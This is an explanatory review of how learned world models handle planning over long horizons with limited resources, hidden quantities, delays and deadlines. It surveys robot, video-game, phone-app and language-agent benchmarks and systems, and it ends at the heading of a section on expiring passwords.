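# Can world models plan over time and with scarce resources? The evidence on their limits

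## What a world model is and what planning with limited resources asks of it

A world model is a learned model that takes the current situation and an agent's possible action and predicts what is likely to happen next. The agent may be a robot arm, a video game character or a program that runs a shop. Engineers build world models largely for planning, because an agent that can predict the results of several actions can compare them before choosing one. But plans in a warehouse, a household or a company run over many steps and must stay within limits of money, stock, energy or time. A model that can predict the next second of video may not be able to support such plans.

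The term "world model" covers many different kinds of system. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, found no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. The team defines it as a compressed model of the physical world's state transitions, built with finite computing power. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines it more broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Planning requires predictions that depend on the action taken. For example, a model that forecasts tomorrow's sales without taking price into account can't help a shopkeeper decide what to charge.

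### State, action, observation and transition

Researchers usually describe the problem in the terms of a framework called the partially observable Markov decision process. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, whether or not anyone can see it. The action is what the agent does. The transition is the rule by which the state changes, and it takes the form of a probability:

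p(next state | state, action)

A world model is a learned approximation of the rule for how the world's state changes, or of that rule's visible consequences. The rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*, write it as p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), where t counts the steps. The rule uses probabilities because the same push on the same cup sometimes slides it and sometimes tips it over.

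The word "everything" in the definition of the state matters because the state can include things that a photograph doesn't show. Two delivery vans stand side by side on the same road, one with a full tank and one nearly empty. They look the same in a photograph, but an hour later one is in the next town and the other has run out of fuel at the roadside. The state therefore has to include more than position, and position and fuel together might be enough.

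An observation is what reaches the agent's sensors, and it usually contains less information than the state. This is called partial observability, and the part missing from the current observation is the hidden state. The agent has to infer it from its past observations and actions. Zhu describes the classical method, in which the agent keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and updates it in two steps. The first step applies the transition to the old belief. If the van has driven fifty kilometres, the tank should be about three litres lower. The second step uses Bayes' rule to correct the result with the new observation. If the warning light is off, a nearly empty tank becomes less probable. Most learned world models don't calculate these probabilities explicitly. They compress the history into a list of numbers, which has to serve as the belief, as Zidan, Pan and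 colleagues (2026) explain in *World Models*. This compression may lose information about the fuel level.

### The planning loop

A world model predicts the results of actions, and a planning program uses those predictions to choose what to do. The agent first observes its situation. The program then proposes several action sequences and runs the model forward on each, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. The resulting sequence of predicted states is called a rollout, and the number of steps it covers is its horizon. The program scores each rollout against the goal, and the agent carries out the first action of the best one, then observes again and repeats the procedure. Control engineers call this model predictive control (MPC). The agent discards the rest of the plan after each step because a new observation corrects whatever the model got wrong.

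V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot-arm model from Meta, is an example of this loop. Meta trained it on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and the arm's recorded movements (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025). The goal is a photograph of the finished job. An encoder, a network that compresses images, turns both the camera image and the goal photograph into arrays of numerical features. The planner draws 800 candidate movements at random, the model predicts the features each would lead to, and the planner scores each movement by the distance between those features and the goal's. The planner then concentrates its random draws around the best candidates, repeats this ten times, and the arm makes the resulting movement. Each movement took 16 seconds of computing. In two laboratories absent from the training data, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%.

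Those are good results for so little robot data, though people supplied much of the plan. The timed runs used a horizon of a single step. For the pick-and-place jobs, the experimenters also gave the planner photographs of subgoals: the object in the gripper, then the object near its destination. They fixed how many steps the arm should spend on each stage. The *V-JEPA 2* paper gives two reasons for these choices. Prediction errors accumulate over a long rollout, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. If a robot has only four actions to choose from at each step, there are about a million possible sequences over ten steps and about a trillion over twenty.

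### Where the idea comes from

The usual starting point is *The Nature of Explanation* (Craik, 1943), in which the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions. The organism can use this model to try out alternatives before facing them in reality, just as an engineer can design a bridge in thought without building several and sending a train over each. Craik also cited Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but predicts the water level because it combines oscillations in the way the tides do. A model need only work like the original in the respects that matter at the moment. Craik added that every such model must break down somewhere, which limits how far it can be trusted for planning.

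Richard Sutton turned the idea into a learning program around 1990. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes Dyna, a design that learns by trial and error in the real environment while learning a model of that environment, which it then uses for practice. Sutton tested it in a maze of six by nine squares with a reward only at the exit. For every real step, the program took zero, ten or a hundred hypothetical steps in its model. With a hundred, it had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Without practice in the model, it learned only the last move before the exit on its first trip and one more move on its second.

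During this practice, a value function spreads backwards through the maze. It is a learned estimate of the total future reward to be expected from each state. Under Sutton's condition, a value function is correct when the value of each state equals the most that any single action can offer, counting the reward for that action plus the value of the state it leads to. If the values are right, looking one step ahead is enough, because they already include the rewards expected later. This will matter below for deciding how to value a half-empty battery.

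The modern use of the term "world model" owes most to *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which rebuilt the idea with neural networks that learn from raw images. The agent had a vision network that compressed each frame of a game into 32 numbers, a memory network that predicted the next 32 numbers from the current ones and the action, and a small controller with 867 adjustable parameters that chose what to do. In a car-racing game with a pass mark of 900, the full agent averaged 906 points over 100 tracks, and a version without the memory network averaged 632. For a second game, in which the player dodges fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely in a simulation generated by the model and then transferred it to the real game.

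### Latent models, video models and language models

The descendants of this work fall into three families, according to what they predict.

Latent world models predict compressed internal features, as the memory network of Ha and Schmidhuber did. One line of these models is the Dreamer series, which learns behaviour by practising inside its own predictions. Zhu explains that Dreamer is trained to keep enough information in the features for a decoder to rebuild the original image. The other line, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), drops the rebuilding and trains on the features alone. V-JEPA 2-AC belongs to this line, and *RoboJEPA* (2026) is a recent attempt to scale up the same kind of predictor for robots. Both lines are attractive because they are economical, since a robot does not need to predict the grain of the table. But compression can also discard information needed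 for planning. In the extreme case Zhu gives, an encoder turns every situation into the same constant, which makes prediction perfect but planning impossible. Milder versions seem a real risk for resources, because a fuel gauge is a few pixels in the corner of an image and a network that drops it loses very little accuracy on the next frame.

Video world models generate each new frame of a scene from the history so far and the latest control input, whereas an ordinary video generator takes one instruction and returns a whole clip, as Liu and colleagues point out. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Genie. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) presented a version that generates explorable scenes at 24 frames per second, and called world models a key stepping stone towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a claim that other researchers dispute. Its successor, Genie 4,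 appeared in October 2026 and keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) reports that continuous control currently lasts about one minute.

Genie does not plan. Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that Genie 3 has no information about the agent's goal and only simulates what follows from the agent's actions. Mynavi News explains that with Genie 4, a separate language model breaks the goal into steps, checks the generated frames to see whether each step succeeded, and revises the plan if a step failed.

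Language models make up the third family. They learn to predict the next piece of a text, and a text can record an interaction, such as a web page, a click, and the page that followed. A model trained on such records can estimate what a click will do, and Zhu lists several systems, including WebDreamer, that use a language model this way as a simulator for web agents. The same training teaches the model which click people tend to make next, so one network can both predict outcomes and choose actions. Quanta Magazine counts Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever among the prominent researchers who believe that large language models already contain something like Craik's small-scale model. Zhu cautions that a plausible continuation may not be an accurate prediction, and that ordinary training on text does not guarantee reliable forecasts for unfamiliar actions or over long interactions.

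### What a limited resource adds

In Sutton's maze, a wrong turn adds only a few steps, and the program can still reach the exit from any square, however long it has wandered. If its resources were limited, it could run out before it got there.

A scarce resource is a limited quantity with competing uses, each of which uses it up or temporarily occupies it. It has to be part of the state because, as in the example of the two vans, no rule can correctly predict where a van will be in an hour without its fuel level. The resource also determines which actions are possible, since a van with an empty tank cannot drive and a firm without cash cannot order stock. Using it now changes what is possible later, perhaps much later. For example, a purchase on Monday may leave a firm unable to pay a wage on Friday, with nothing visibly wrong in between.

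Designers of learning agents often account for resources in the reward instead of the state. Zhu mentions that a robot's reward may include energy consumption and execution time. Such a penalty makes thrifty plans score better, but the penalty is the same for each unit of energy, even though using the last unit leaves the robot unable to move. The penalty therefore cannot replace a record of the remaining energy in the state.

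Resources also differ in whether and how they become available again. Once the agent has used fuel or cash, only a refill or new income restores it. A firm still owns a tent it has rented out, but nobody else can have it until it comes back on Sunday, so the state must include the return date as well as the number of tents. Labour combines both cases, because a worker is available again tomorrow but today's hours are gone. Time cannot be stored or topped up, and it passes whether the agent acts or waits. It enters plans as delays, such as when an order placed today arrives on Thursday, and as deadlines, after which an otherwise good action earns nothing. Delays also create hidden state, since a camera pointed at the shelves cannot show goods that are still on a lorry.

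### A robot with ten units of charge

In a small example that combines these points, a delivery robot starts with a full battery of ten units. It must collect a parcel from the post room and take it to the workshop. Each minute of travel uses one unit of charge, and the charger restores one unit per minute. The post room is seven minutes from the start. The charger is four minutes from the start and four from the post room. The workshop is five minutes beyond the post room, and there are no other corridors.

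| Minute | Straight to the post room | By way of the charger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At the start, 10 units | At the start, 10 units |
| 4 | In the corridor, 6 units | Reaches the charger, 6 units |
| 7 | Collects the parcel, 3 units | Still charging, 9 units |
| 8 | Heads for the workshop, 2 units | Leaves the charger, 10 units |
| 10 | Stops in the corridor, 0 units | On the way to the post room, 8 units |
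| 12 | Stranded | Collects the parcel, 6 units |
| 17 | Stranded | Delivers the parcel, 1 unit |

The direct route is better for the first errand because it collects the parcel five minutes sooner. But it makes the second errand impossible, because the three units left at the post room are not enough to reach either the workshop or the charger. Replanning at the post room is too late. The robot can turn round and just reach the charger up to the third minute, but not from the fourth, and nothing in the camera image shows where that change happens.

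An ordinary program solves this puzzle easily because its programmer stored the charge as a number and told the program to subtract from it. A learned model must pick this up from data. The puzzle requires five separate abilities, which the model and its planner must have between them.

The robot's camera does not show the charge, so the model must track quantities exactly. If the model predicted four units at the post room instead of three, the charger would seem within reach and the direct route would seem safe. The model must also track time, because charging takes minutes, during which the scene hardly changes, and a deadline can change how much the robot should charge. If the workshop closes at minute 16, a full charge makes the robot late, while three minutes of charging gets it there exactly on time with an empty battery.

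The model must also predict far ahead. The successful plan takes 17 steps, and each prediction builds on the one before, so small errors can grow. Even with perfect predictions, a planner may not be able to choose the right actions for a distant goal. A planner with a horizon of seven minutes will pick the direct route, because no other route collects the parcel in that time. A score based on the distance to the post room will favour the direct corridor at every step.

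The fifth ability is valuing resources. Suppose the planner's horizon ends at minute 12. The robot can have the parcel by then under either plan, with three units of charge left if it went directly and waited at the post room, or six if it charged first. The planner has to judge what the remaining charge is worth. Six units are enough for the whole second errand, while three are worth nothing because every use for them is out of range. The value of a unit depends on what else the robot could still do with it (its opportunity cost), which a battery gauge doesn't show.

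## How world models keep track of quantities that cannot be seen

The delivery robot gets its parcel to the workshop only if its model correctly predicts how much battery charge it will have at the post room, and no camera image shows the charge. The same problem arises with the cash in an account, the ammunition in a gun or the health of a wounded character. Most experiments on such quantities use video games, because the game program stores the true values and researchers can compare them with what a model generates.

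### Why a model trained on pictures has little reason to count

A video world model learns by reducing the difference between the frames it generates and the frames that actually followed. A fuel gauge or ammunition counter in the corner of the image hardly affects that difference, because a counter of 20 by 15 pixels fills less than a tenth of one per cent of an 832 by 480 frame. If the game doesn't show the counter, an error in the count does not add to the difference at all until the gun runs empty. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Programmable World Model* that training on pixels rewards plausible frames and never explicitly requires a lasting record of the facts behind them.

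The count starts to matter when an outcome depends on it. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to States*, give the example of a sword stroke that kills or merely wounds, depending on the target's remaining health. Suppose an enemy has either 10 or 20 points of health left, the screen doesn't show which, and a stroke removes 10. The same frame and the same stroke then lead to a dead enemy in one case and a standing one in the other. If h is the hidden value, the probability of the next frame is a sum over its possible values:

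p(next frame | past frames, action) = Σₕ p(next frame | past frames, action, h) × p(h | past frames)

If the past frames leave both values of h equally likely, the best possible prediction gives each ending a probability of one half. A video generator picks one ending and renders it convincingly, but it is wrong half the time. To do better, the model would have to count the earlier strokes, which may lie outside the window of recent frames it receives as input. Even a perfect memory of the frames would not help if the enemy was already wounded when the video began.

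Models trained on pictures store some quantities. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examined two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. A linear formula could recover object positions and the score from the models' internal activity. When Zhang shifted that activity in the direction the formula gave, the predictions changed to match, so the models were using the information. But both games show the ball and the score on the screen, so a model that failed to track them would have produced visibly wrong frames.

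The results are worse for things that leave the picture. Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, found that video world models have trouble continuing processes such as pouring water and melting ice when the camera turns away or the view is blocked. Models can also get a visible number wrong. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model as a Game*, built a minimal game in which a black square moves past a row of buildings and a counter rises by one at each gap. Existing generative models often made the counter jump abruptly.

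Defenders of implicit storage can reply that a planner doesn't need a readable number. *Marionette* (2026) notes that in a latent world model built for control, the state is used to choose actions and need not be exact or intelligible to a person. Such models also learn from ordinary video, without anyone having to record the hidden values. This is a good argument for the position of a cup, since a small error shows up in the next camera image and the arm corrects it. It is weaker for a battery, where an error of one unit could strand the delivery robot before any camera image revealed the mistake. There is little direct evidence on how latent planners handle such cases. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026), for example, probes what three kinds of video predictor retain of a hidden object, but leaves out V-JEPA 2-AC, the version that plans.

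### Same frame, same action, different ending

In *State World Models*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) turned the problem of identical frames into a benchmark called WorldState-Bench, which contains 50 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair have the same starting picture and action but different hidden values, and a written rule requires a different ending for each. The paper gives the example of a chest that should open only for a player who holds a key. The team checked every starting picture in eight rounds for clues to the hidden value. In 42 of the pairs, the value determines which object responds to the action, such as whether a stone door rises or a brazier flares up. Each hidden value is one of two alternatives, so the benchmark involves no arithmetic.

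The team tested 11 video models: four ordinary generators that animate a picture and seven interactive world models. Each model produced a clip of a few seconds for each case. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, then classified the ending shown in each clip. On a sample of 102 clips, its classification matched that of the majority of human raters 91% of the time.

The scores are easy to misread without knowing what the instructions contained. The simpler instruction described the scene and the action, stated both branches of the rule, and gave the hidden value and the outcome that followed from it. A fuller instruction also described the required final state and asked the model to maintain it. A third condition used the Stateful Harness, a program the team built to work out the result before the video model draws it. The table gives the results for MiniMax-H3, one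 of the four ordinary generators.

| Instruction to MiniMax-H3 | Pairs with both endings right | Pairs with both right and no sign of the forbidden ending |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, hidden value and its consequence | 32% | 0% |
| The same, plus a description of the final state | 64% | 4% |
| Written by the Stateful Harness | 92% | 90% |

With the simpler instruction, the best result of any model was 32%. Wan2.2, another ordinary generator, matched it, and the best interactive world model reached 26%. Poor memory can't explain these failures, because the instruction stated the hidden value and the models had nothing to remember or count. They often generated a video that did not depend on the value they were given.

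Scored one clip at a time, MiniMax-H3 produced the right ending in 66 of its 100 clips. Of these, 32 came from the 16 pairs in which it got both endings right, and the other 34 came one each from the remaining 34 pairs. The judge could identify an ending in every clip, so in each of those 34 pairs the model must have drawn the same ending twice. Random guessing would have swapped the two endings in about a quarter of the pairs, but the model never swapped them. The hidden value determined the ending in about a third of the pairs and had no effect in the rest.

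Describing the final state in the instruction reduced the number of wrong endings from 34 clips to 18. That description left no rule to apply, so the 18 remaining errors are failures to draw what the text described. The other 16 errors look more like failures to apply the rule, although the two kinds of error can't be fully separated, because the simpler instruction had already named the consequence. Some of the interactive models failed at a more basic step. In 84% of the clips from HY-WorldPlay, the judge could not make out either ending, so those clips don't show whether the model can follow a rule.

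The stricter score in the last column accepts a pair only if the forbidden outcome never appears in either clip. MiniMax-H3 scored 4% even when the instruction spelled out the final state, and the best of the 11 models, Wan2.2, scored 26%. With this fuller instruction, the share of MiniMax-H3 clips that ended correctly but also showed the forbidden outcome rose from 40% to 53%. A planner that used such a clip as a rollout would find evidence for both outcomes.

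The Stateful Harness keeps the hidden values in a ledger, a list of named quantities. Before play begins, a language model turns a description of the world into a small program of rules. Each rule changes the ledger in a set way if the ledger and the chosen action meet its condition. The program applies the rules, fills in a form that describes the resulting event, and turns the form into an instruction for the video model, whose weights stay unchanged. A vision-language model then examines the finished clip and proposes updates to the ledger, and the program accepts only those that agree with the rules. In one 15-turn demonstration, a traveller's stamina falls from 28 to 0, the traveller can then only walk slowly, and a rest restores stamina to 60.

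Zhang and colleagues attribute the last 28 points of improvement, from 64% to 92%, to the combination of the executed rules, the compiled instruction and a reference image. With 50 pairs, the 95% interval for that gain runs from 12 to 44 points. Rule execution alone can hardly explain the gain, since the fuller instruction already contained the correct answer. The reference image doesn't seem to explain much of it either. Adding the image to the simpler instruction raised the share of pairs with two different endings from 32% to 46%, but adding it to the fuller one raised the share only from 64% to 66%, and the harness reached 96% with or without it. The wording is a likelier cause, because both ordinary instructions describe the forbidden branch as well as the correct one, whereas the harness's form has fields for the actor, the action and the end state but none for the branch that didn't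 apply. The 92% therefore largely measures how well MiniMax-H3 draws an event that the text describes clearly. The rule program supplies the right description on every turn, so a person doesn't have to work it out.

### Predicting the numbers alongside the picture

A learned model can also track the quantities itself if it has to predict them as numbers. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *StatePlay* with the fighting game Street Fighter 3. They ran the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the original hardware, and read five values from its memory: the timer, both fighters' health and both fighters' skill meters. A fighter needs a full skill meter to perform a special attack called a super art. The team cut the recordings into 10,000 five-second clips and made sure that 4,000 of them showed a win, a loss, or a successful or failed super art, because these events are rare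 in ordinary play.

StatePlay has a video branch with 5 billion parameters, which generates the frames, and a state branch with 0.76 billion, which predicts the five numbers. The two branches exchange information throughout the network, so a predicted health of zero can influence the picture of the fighter. The model receives the true values for the first frame and predicts the rest. With each quantity's range normalised to 1, its average error was 0.053, or about five points on a health bar of 100.

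To test whether the videos obeyed the game's rules, Lin and colleagues had two commercial AI models classify 100 test clips, for example by who won or whether a super art succeeded. According to one judge, StatePlay got 82.3% right. The best competing model, ReactiveGWM, had trained on the same clips without predicting the numbers and got 63.7%. The other judge gave lower scores but the same gap. The paper reports the gain of 18.6 percentage points as 18.6%, but relative to ReactiveGWM's score it is 29%.

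In this game the health bars and skill meters are on the screen, so ReactiveGWM had the quantities in its input. It still generated an opponent who kept attacking with no health left, and it failed to produce a super art when the meter was full. Having a quantity in the input was evidently not enough for the model to learn what follows from it. When a single shared network was trained to predict both numbers and frames, rule-following reached only 64.7%, about the same as without the numbers. It improved greatly when the numbers had a separate branch.

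Five seconds is very short for a planning test, and every clip starts from the true values, so errors have little time to build up. The delivery robot's successful plan lasts 17 minutes and ends with one unit left in its ten-unit battery. An error of 0.053 would be about half a unit on that battery. StatePlay has also learned only one game. Its numbers are continuous estimates, so they may fall on the wrong side of a threshold such as a full meter.

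*MASS* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more thorough version of the idea over longer stretches. Its system represents a game entirely as records with fixed fields, such as a snake's body, its heading and whether it is alive. One network learns from recorded play how the records change, and another draws each player's view from them. People specify the fields but don't write the rules of movement, growth or collision. In a version of Snake that ran for 128 steps, the team used an automatic reader to recover the state of the game from the generated frames. MASS scored 0.764 for overall recovery, against 0.128 for the best model that carried its memory in video. The records helped much less with the number of objects, for which MASS scored 0.234 against 0.141.

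The same experiment shows that picture quality is a poor guide to how well a model tracks quantities. When Cai and colleagues replaced the separate records with one dense grid, a standard measure of perceptual error rose only slightly, from 0.098 to 0.123, but the reader's recovery score fell to zero.

MASS also ran a world of 1,024 simulated players for 10,000 steps. This is an impressive test of stability, but parts of the state are well formed by design because the software allows each field only its permitted values. A well-formed state can still be false, just as a bank balance of £300 is a valid number even when the account holds £200. The model also did not have to predict the food that appeared at random, which came from recordings of the game.

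The advantage of predicting quantities is that the model learns the rules from examples and people can inspect the numbers. The main drawback is that this requires recordings with matching values, which Li and colleagues point out are scarce. To help fill the gap, they collected over 90 hours of the game Black Myth: Wukong. The game's engine exported health, stamina and equipment for each frame, and the team removed the on-screen display, so these quantities are hidden from a model that receives only the picture. A warehouse has no engine that can export its true state, although its stock records may come close.

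### Leaving the arithmetic to code

Huang and colleagues object that in StatePlay and MASS, any error in a predicted state feeds into the next prediction. Ordinary code doesn't have this problem, because it gets seven every time it subtracts three from ten. *Model as a Game*, the study with the jumping counter, offers an early compromise. A small network decides whether the square has just passed a gap. If it has, ordinary code adds one to the score and gives the digits to the video model to draw.

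This removes errors of addition but not errors of detection, which can also accumulate. If a detector catches 99% of events and its misses are independent, it has a 63% chance of missing at least one of 100 events. After a miss, the count stays wrong until something corrects it.

Later systems also use code to handle events. In *Programmable World Model*, a language model writes a program that sets each character's health and allegiance and the effects of actions such as shooting. A simple engine runs the program and tracks characters even when they are off screen. It represents each character as a labelled box in three-dimensional space, and a video model turns the boxes into realistic frames. On 50 combat clips, the number of living characters in the picture matched the engine's number in 94% of sampled frames, compared with 41% and 32% for two video world models that received the changes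 as text. When a character died in the engine, the video showed a dead character 98% of the time, compared with 58% and 8% for the other two models. The test treats the engine's state as the truth, so the scores measure how closely the video follows the engine, not whether any network can track health.

This approach no longer has to be slow. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a delay of 112 milliseconds between a key press and the first frame that reflects it, on a single consumer graphics card. Its engine keeps health, inventory and quest progress in code. When a user asked for new features, a language model added limited ammunition and a shield that wears out. The evaluation measures speed and shows sample videos, but does not score how well the pictures follow the rules. Code is also easy to change. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes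 Fight World Model, which works out the combat of Street Fighter II in an engine, so a designer can change how much damage a blow does without retraining the network that draws it.

### Whether the combined system is still a learned world model

In *Matrix-Game 4.0*, code calculates the next state, including health and ammunition, from the present state and the action, and the network draws the picture. Zhang and colleagues describe the division this way, and they train a separate drawing model for each game. For these quantities, the system is a conventional simulator with learned graphics, and its network hardly qualifies as a world model if that means a learned predictor of how a situation changes when an agent acts. MASS fits this definition better because its network learned the transitions from recorded play.

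A program can be a learned world model if a system infers it from observations and revises it when its predictions fail. In these game systems, a language model wrote the code, and its knowledge of how shields and ammunition work seems to have come from training. But the rules come from a person's description of a world that doesn't exist yet, so nothing can show them to be false. For example, a stroke removes 10 points of health if the designer decides that it should.

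The Stateful Harness treats a video that contradicts the ledger as a drawing error, which is sensible when the ledger defines the world. In a warehouse, the stock exists independently of the ledger, so a planner's stock program may subtract correctly and still be wrong after a theft, a breakage or a miscount. An empty shelf is good evidence that a ledger listing six boxes is wrong. The program would need something like the belief update described earlier, in which a new observation can overrule the calculated value.

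Many of the rules a business depends on are also unknown. Tomorrow's stock equals today's stock plus deliveries minus sales, but nobody can write an exact rule for how many customers will buy at a higher price. The obvious solution is to use code for the accounts and a learned model to estimate sales. Language model agents that run simulated companies can do this accounting with files and scripts. A bad forecast will still lead to a bad order, but the records of stock and cash will be correct.

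## How world models represent time, delays and deadlines

A shop with correct records of its stock and cash can still end up with empty shelves if its planner expects Thursday's delivery on Tuesday. A plan depends on time in several ways, and a model can handle one well but fail at another.

Order is the simplest of four aspects of time, which also include step length, elapsed time and deadlines. The delivery robot must collect the parcel before delivering it, and a model can learn this without learning how long either job takes. Step length is how much time passes in the world with each prediction. Elapsed time is the time since an event, such as the minutes since the robot began to charge. A deadline is the moment after which an option is no longer available, such as minute 16, when the workshop closes.

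Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, write the condition for meeting a deadline as a short formula:

D − τ ≥ R

D is the time from the start to the deadline, τ is the time that has passed, and R is the time the job still needs. A robot that collects the parcel at minute 12 has four minutes left for a five-minute trip, so it will miss the deadline.

Many world models have no value for τ. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *RAR*, note that most interactive models advance by a single fixed step, so they can measure time only by counting steps. This works if every step lasts equally long and something keeps count, but the count is one more quantity that the picture may not show. Predicting every step is also slow. At Genie 3's 24 frames per second, the robot's four minutes at the charger would take 5,760 predictions, nearly all of an unchanging scene.

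### Making the step length an input

A fixed time step causes problems even in a video game. If a model trained on video at 30 frames per second runs on a computer that can generate only 15, its world moves at half speed, and a player who holds the forward key for one second covers half the expected distance. A higher frame rate also captures more detail but shortens the time that a given number of frames covers, since N frames at f frames per second cover only (N − 1)/f seconds. In the game Doom, 213 frames cover about 3 seconds at 70 frames per second and about 15 seconds at 14.

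Rate-Adaptive Rollout (RAR), the method that Liu and colleagues propose, trains one model on video sampled at several rates and tells it how much time separates the frames. It does so through position codes. The network compares each frame with earlier ones, and it marks a frame's place in the sequence by rotating the frame's internal numbers through an angle. Only the difference between two angles affects the comparison. In the usual scheme the angle grows with the frame's number, so a gap of two frames gives the same difference whether it lasted a thirty-fifth of a second or a seventh. RAR rescales the frame number:

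position = frame number × (base rate ÷ sampling rate)

With a base rate of 70, frame 10 of a video at 70 frames per second has position 10. At 14 frames per second the multiplier, called the stride, is 5, so frame 2 also has position 10. Both frames show the scene a seventh of a second after the start, and they now carry the same code. The player's controls use the same scale. During a rollout the program adds up the strides, so it can change the step length midway without discarding the earlier frames.

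The team trained separate models for Doom, Counter-Strike 2 and drone racing, each at three frame rates, and tested them at five. They compared how the speed of visible motion changed between frame rates in the models' videos and in recorded footage. RAR was off by about 4% on average in each environment. A model that received the frame rate as an ordinary extra input was off by 7 to 14%, and one trained at a single rate by 52 to 109%. At rates missing from the training data, RAR's average error was 1.6%, against 14.5% for the model with the extra input. Including slower rates in training also helped with longer videos. After equal numbers of training updates, the picture error on a 12-second Doom rollout was 0.361, against 0.393 for a model trained only at the highest rate.

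These speed scores compare rates with one another, so a model whose simulated world ran 20% too fast at every rate would still score perfectly. The method also works only near the step lengths used in training. With steps twice as long as the longest of these, motion fell 26 to 37% short. The longest training step in Doom was a fourteenth of a second, and skipping the robot's four minutes at the charger would take a step more than 3,000 times longer. Models that predict at several time scales attempt such jumps more directly.

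### Two identical screens and a timer

A position code covers only the frames the model receives. A timer that started before those frames and is still running, but isn't visible in them, is hidden state, like the enemy's health in the sword fight.

*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) examines this problem in world models for phone software, which predict the next screen after a tap so that an agent can compare taps before making one. Its benchmark, StateAliasBench, contains 800 pairs of cases recorded in real Android apps. As in WorldState-Bench, the two cases in each pair have the same picture and action but different hidden states and outcomes.

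In 200 of the pairs, the hidden state is a timer. In one type of pair, a script starts the timer a few minutes earlier in one case than in the other, then opens the same settings page in both. It then moves the phone's clock forward and opens the notifications, which show that one timer has gone off and the other has not. In other pairs, the script pauses one timer and lets the other run. The benchmark records whether each timer is running and how much time remains. The remaining time is the end time minus the present time for a running timer, and it stays constant for a paused one. A delivery on its way to a shop could have the same kind of record, with an arrival time in place of the end time.

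The researchers tested Code2World-8B and gWorld-8B, two models that write the code for the next screen. The table gives the share of timer pairs where each model got both endings right.

| What the model received | Code2World-8B | gWorld-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Current screen and action | 0% | 0% |
| The same, plus the full history | 0% | 0% |
| The same as the first row, plus a timer state recovered from the history | 81% | 86.5% |
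| The same as the first row, plus the true timer state | 95% | 100% |

The first row contains zeros because the input was identical in both cases. But a model that picked one of the two possible endings each time would still have got half the individual cases right. gWorld-8B got 16% right and Code2World-8B got none, so most of their predictions matched neither ending.

The failure with the full history is more informative, because earlier screens could show a clock and the history recorded how long past waits lasted. Neither model used this information to get a pair right. On pairs that depended on copied text, the history raised their scores from zero to 51% and 46%, so they could use some of it. But both models normally work from a single screen, and a long history was an unfamiliar kind of input.

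The recovered state came from a separate network with 2 billion parameters, which the team trained to infer the timer's state from the history. A fixed program then calculated the action's outcome and added it to the world model's instructions. As with the Stateful Harness, the highest scores therefore show mainly that the models can draw an event that their instructions describe. The separate network did learn to recover the remaining time, but its accuracy depended on the app. It recovered the exact timer state in 88% of cases with long histories but only 72% in a test that switched to different apps.

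### Agents that ignore the time between messages

Language model agents have a similar gap in their input. The text of a conversation is the same whether a second or a week passes between two messages, unless someone adds the time.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in 76 scenarios, ranging from stock markets, which change within seconds, to published regulations, which hardly change. In each of 1,864 conversations, an agent has already looked something up or carried out a request. The user returns after a short, medium or long gap with another question, and the agent must either answer from what it has or call a tool again. Human raters judged which was better, and the researchers kept 3,016 cases on which the raters clearly agreed. Choosing at random would score 50%.

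The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. Most models called tools more often once they had timestamps, even when the old answer was still good. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, which suggests that they measured elapsed time by the number of turns, much as a video model counts steps. A one-line reminder about elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably, and training on similar cases greatly improved small open models.

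The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current agents. A later experiment on one of those models found a similar result. *TIME* (Das, 2026) gave Qwen3-32B 77 short dialogues with a timestamp on each of the user's turns. The model's replies had to reflect, for example, that a long absence had made an earlier assumption out of date. It scored 37 out of 100 with reasoning switched on, and 65 after training to respond to such cues.

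ChronoState isolates the use of elapsed time in a more controlled way. Siavoshian and colleagues trained small additions to a 3-billion-parameter language model, which then had to choose among four actions, such as reusing stored data, waiting for a job or reporting a missed deadline. The prompt gave the fixed quantities, such as how long stored data stays valid. The researchers supplied the elapsed time separately, as numbers that adjusted the model's internal activity, so they could change it without changing the prompt.

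The model chose the correct action in 93% of cases when given the true time, 55% when the time was set to zero, and 33% when given the time from a different case. When the wrong time called for a different action, the model chose that action about nine times out of ten, so it was clearly using the time but could not detect that it was false. Putting the time in the prompt and training on such prompts raised accuracy to 99%. Without any training, the model scored 37% with or without the timestamp.

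The learned skill was narrow. A quota that resets after an hour follows the same form of rule as a job that finishes after an hour, but the model scored 51% on cases that involved only quotas. Its training had covered the job rule on its own, but quotas only in combination with other constraints. A few lines of code get every case right, and Siavoshian and colleagues recommend code for simple deadlines.

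### A password that vanishes after 20 seconds

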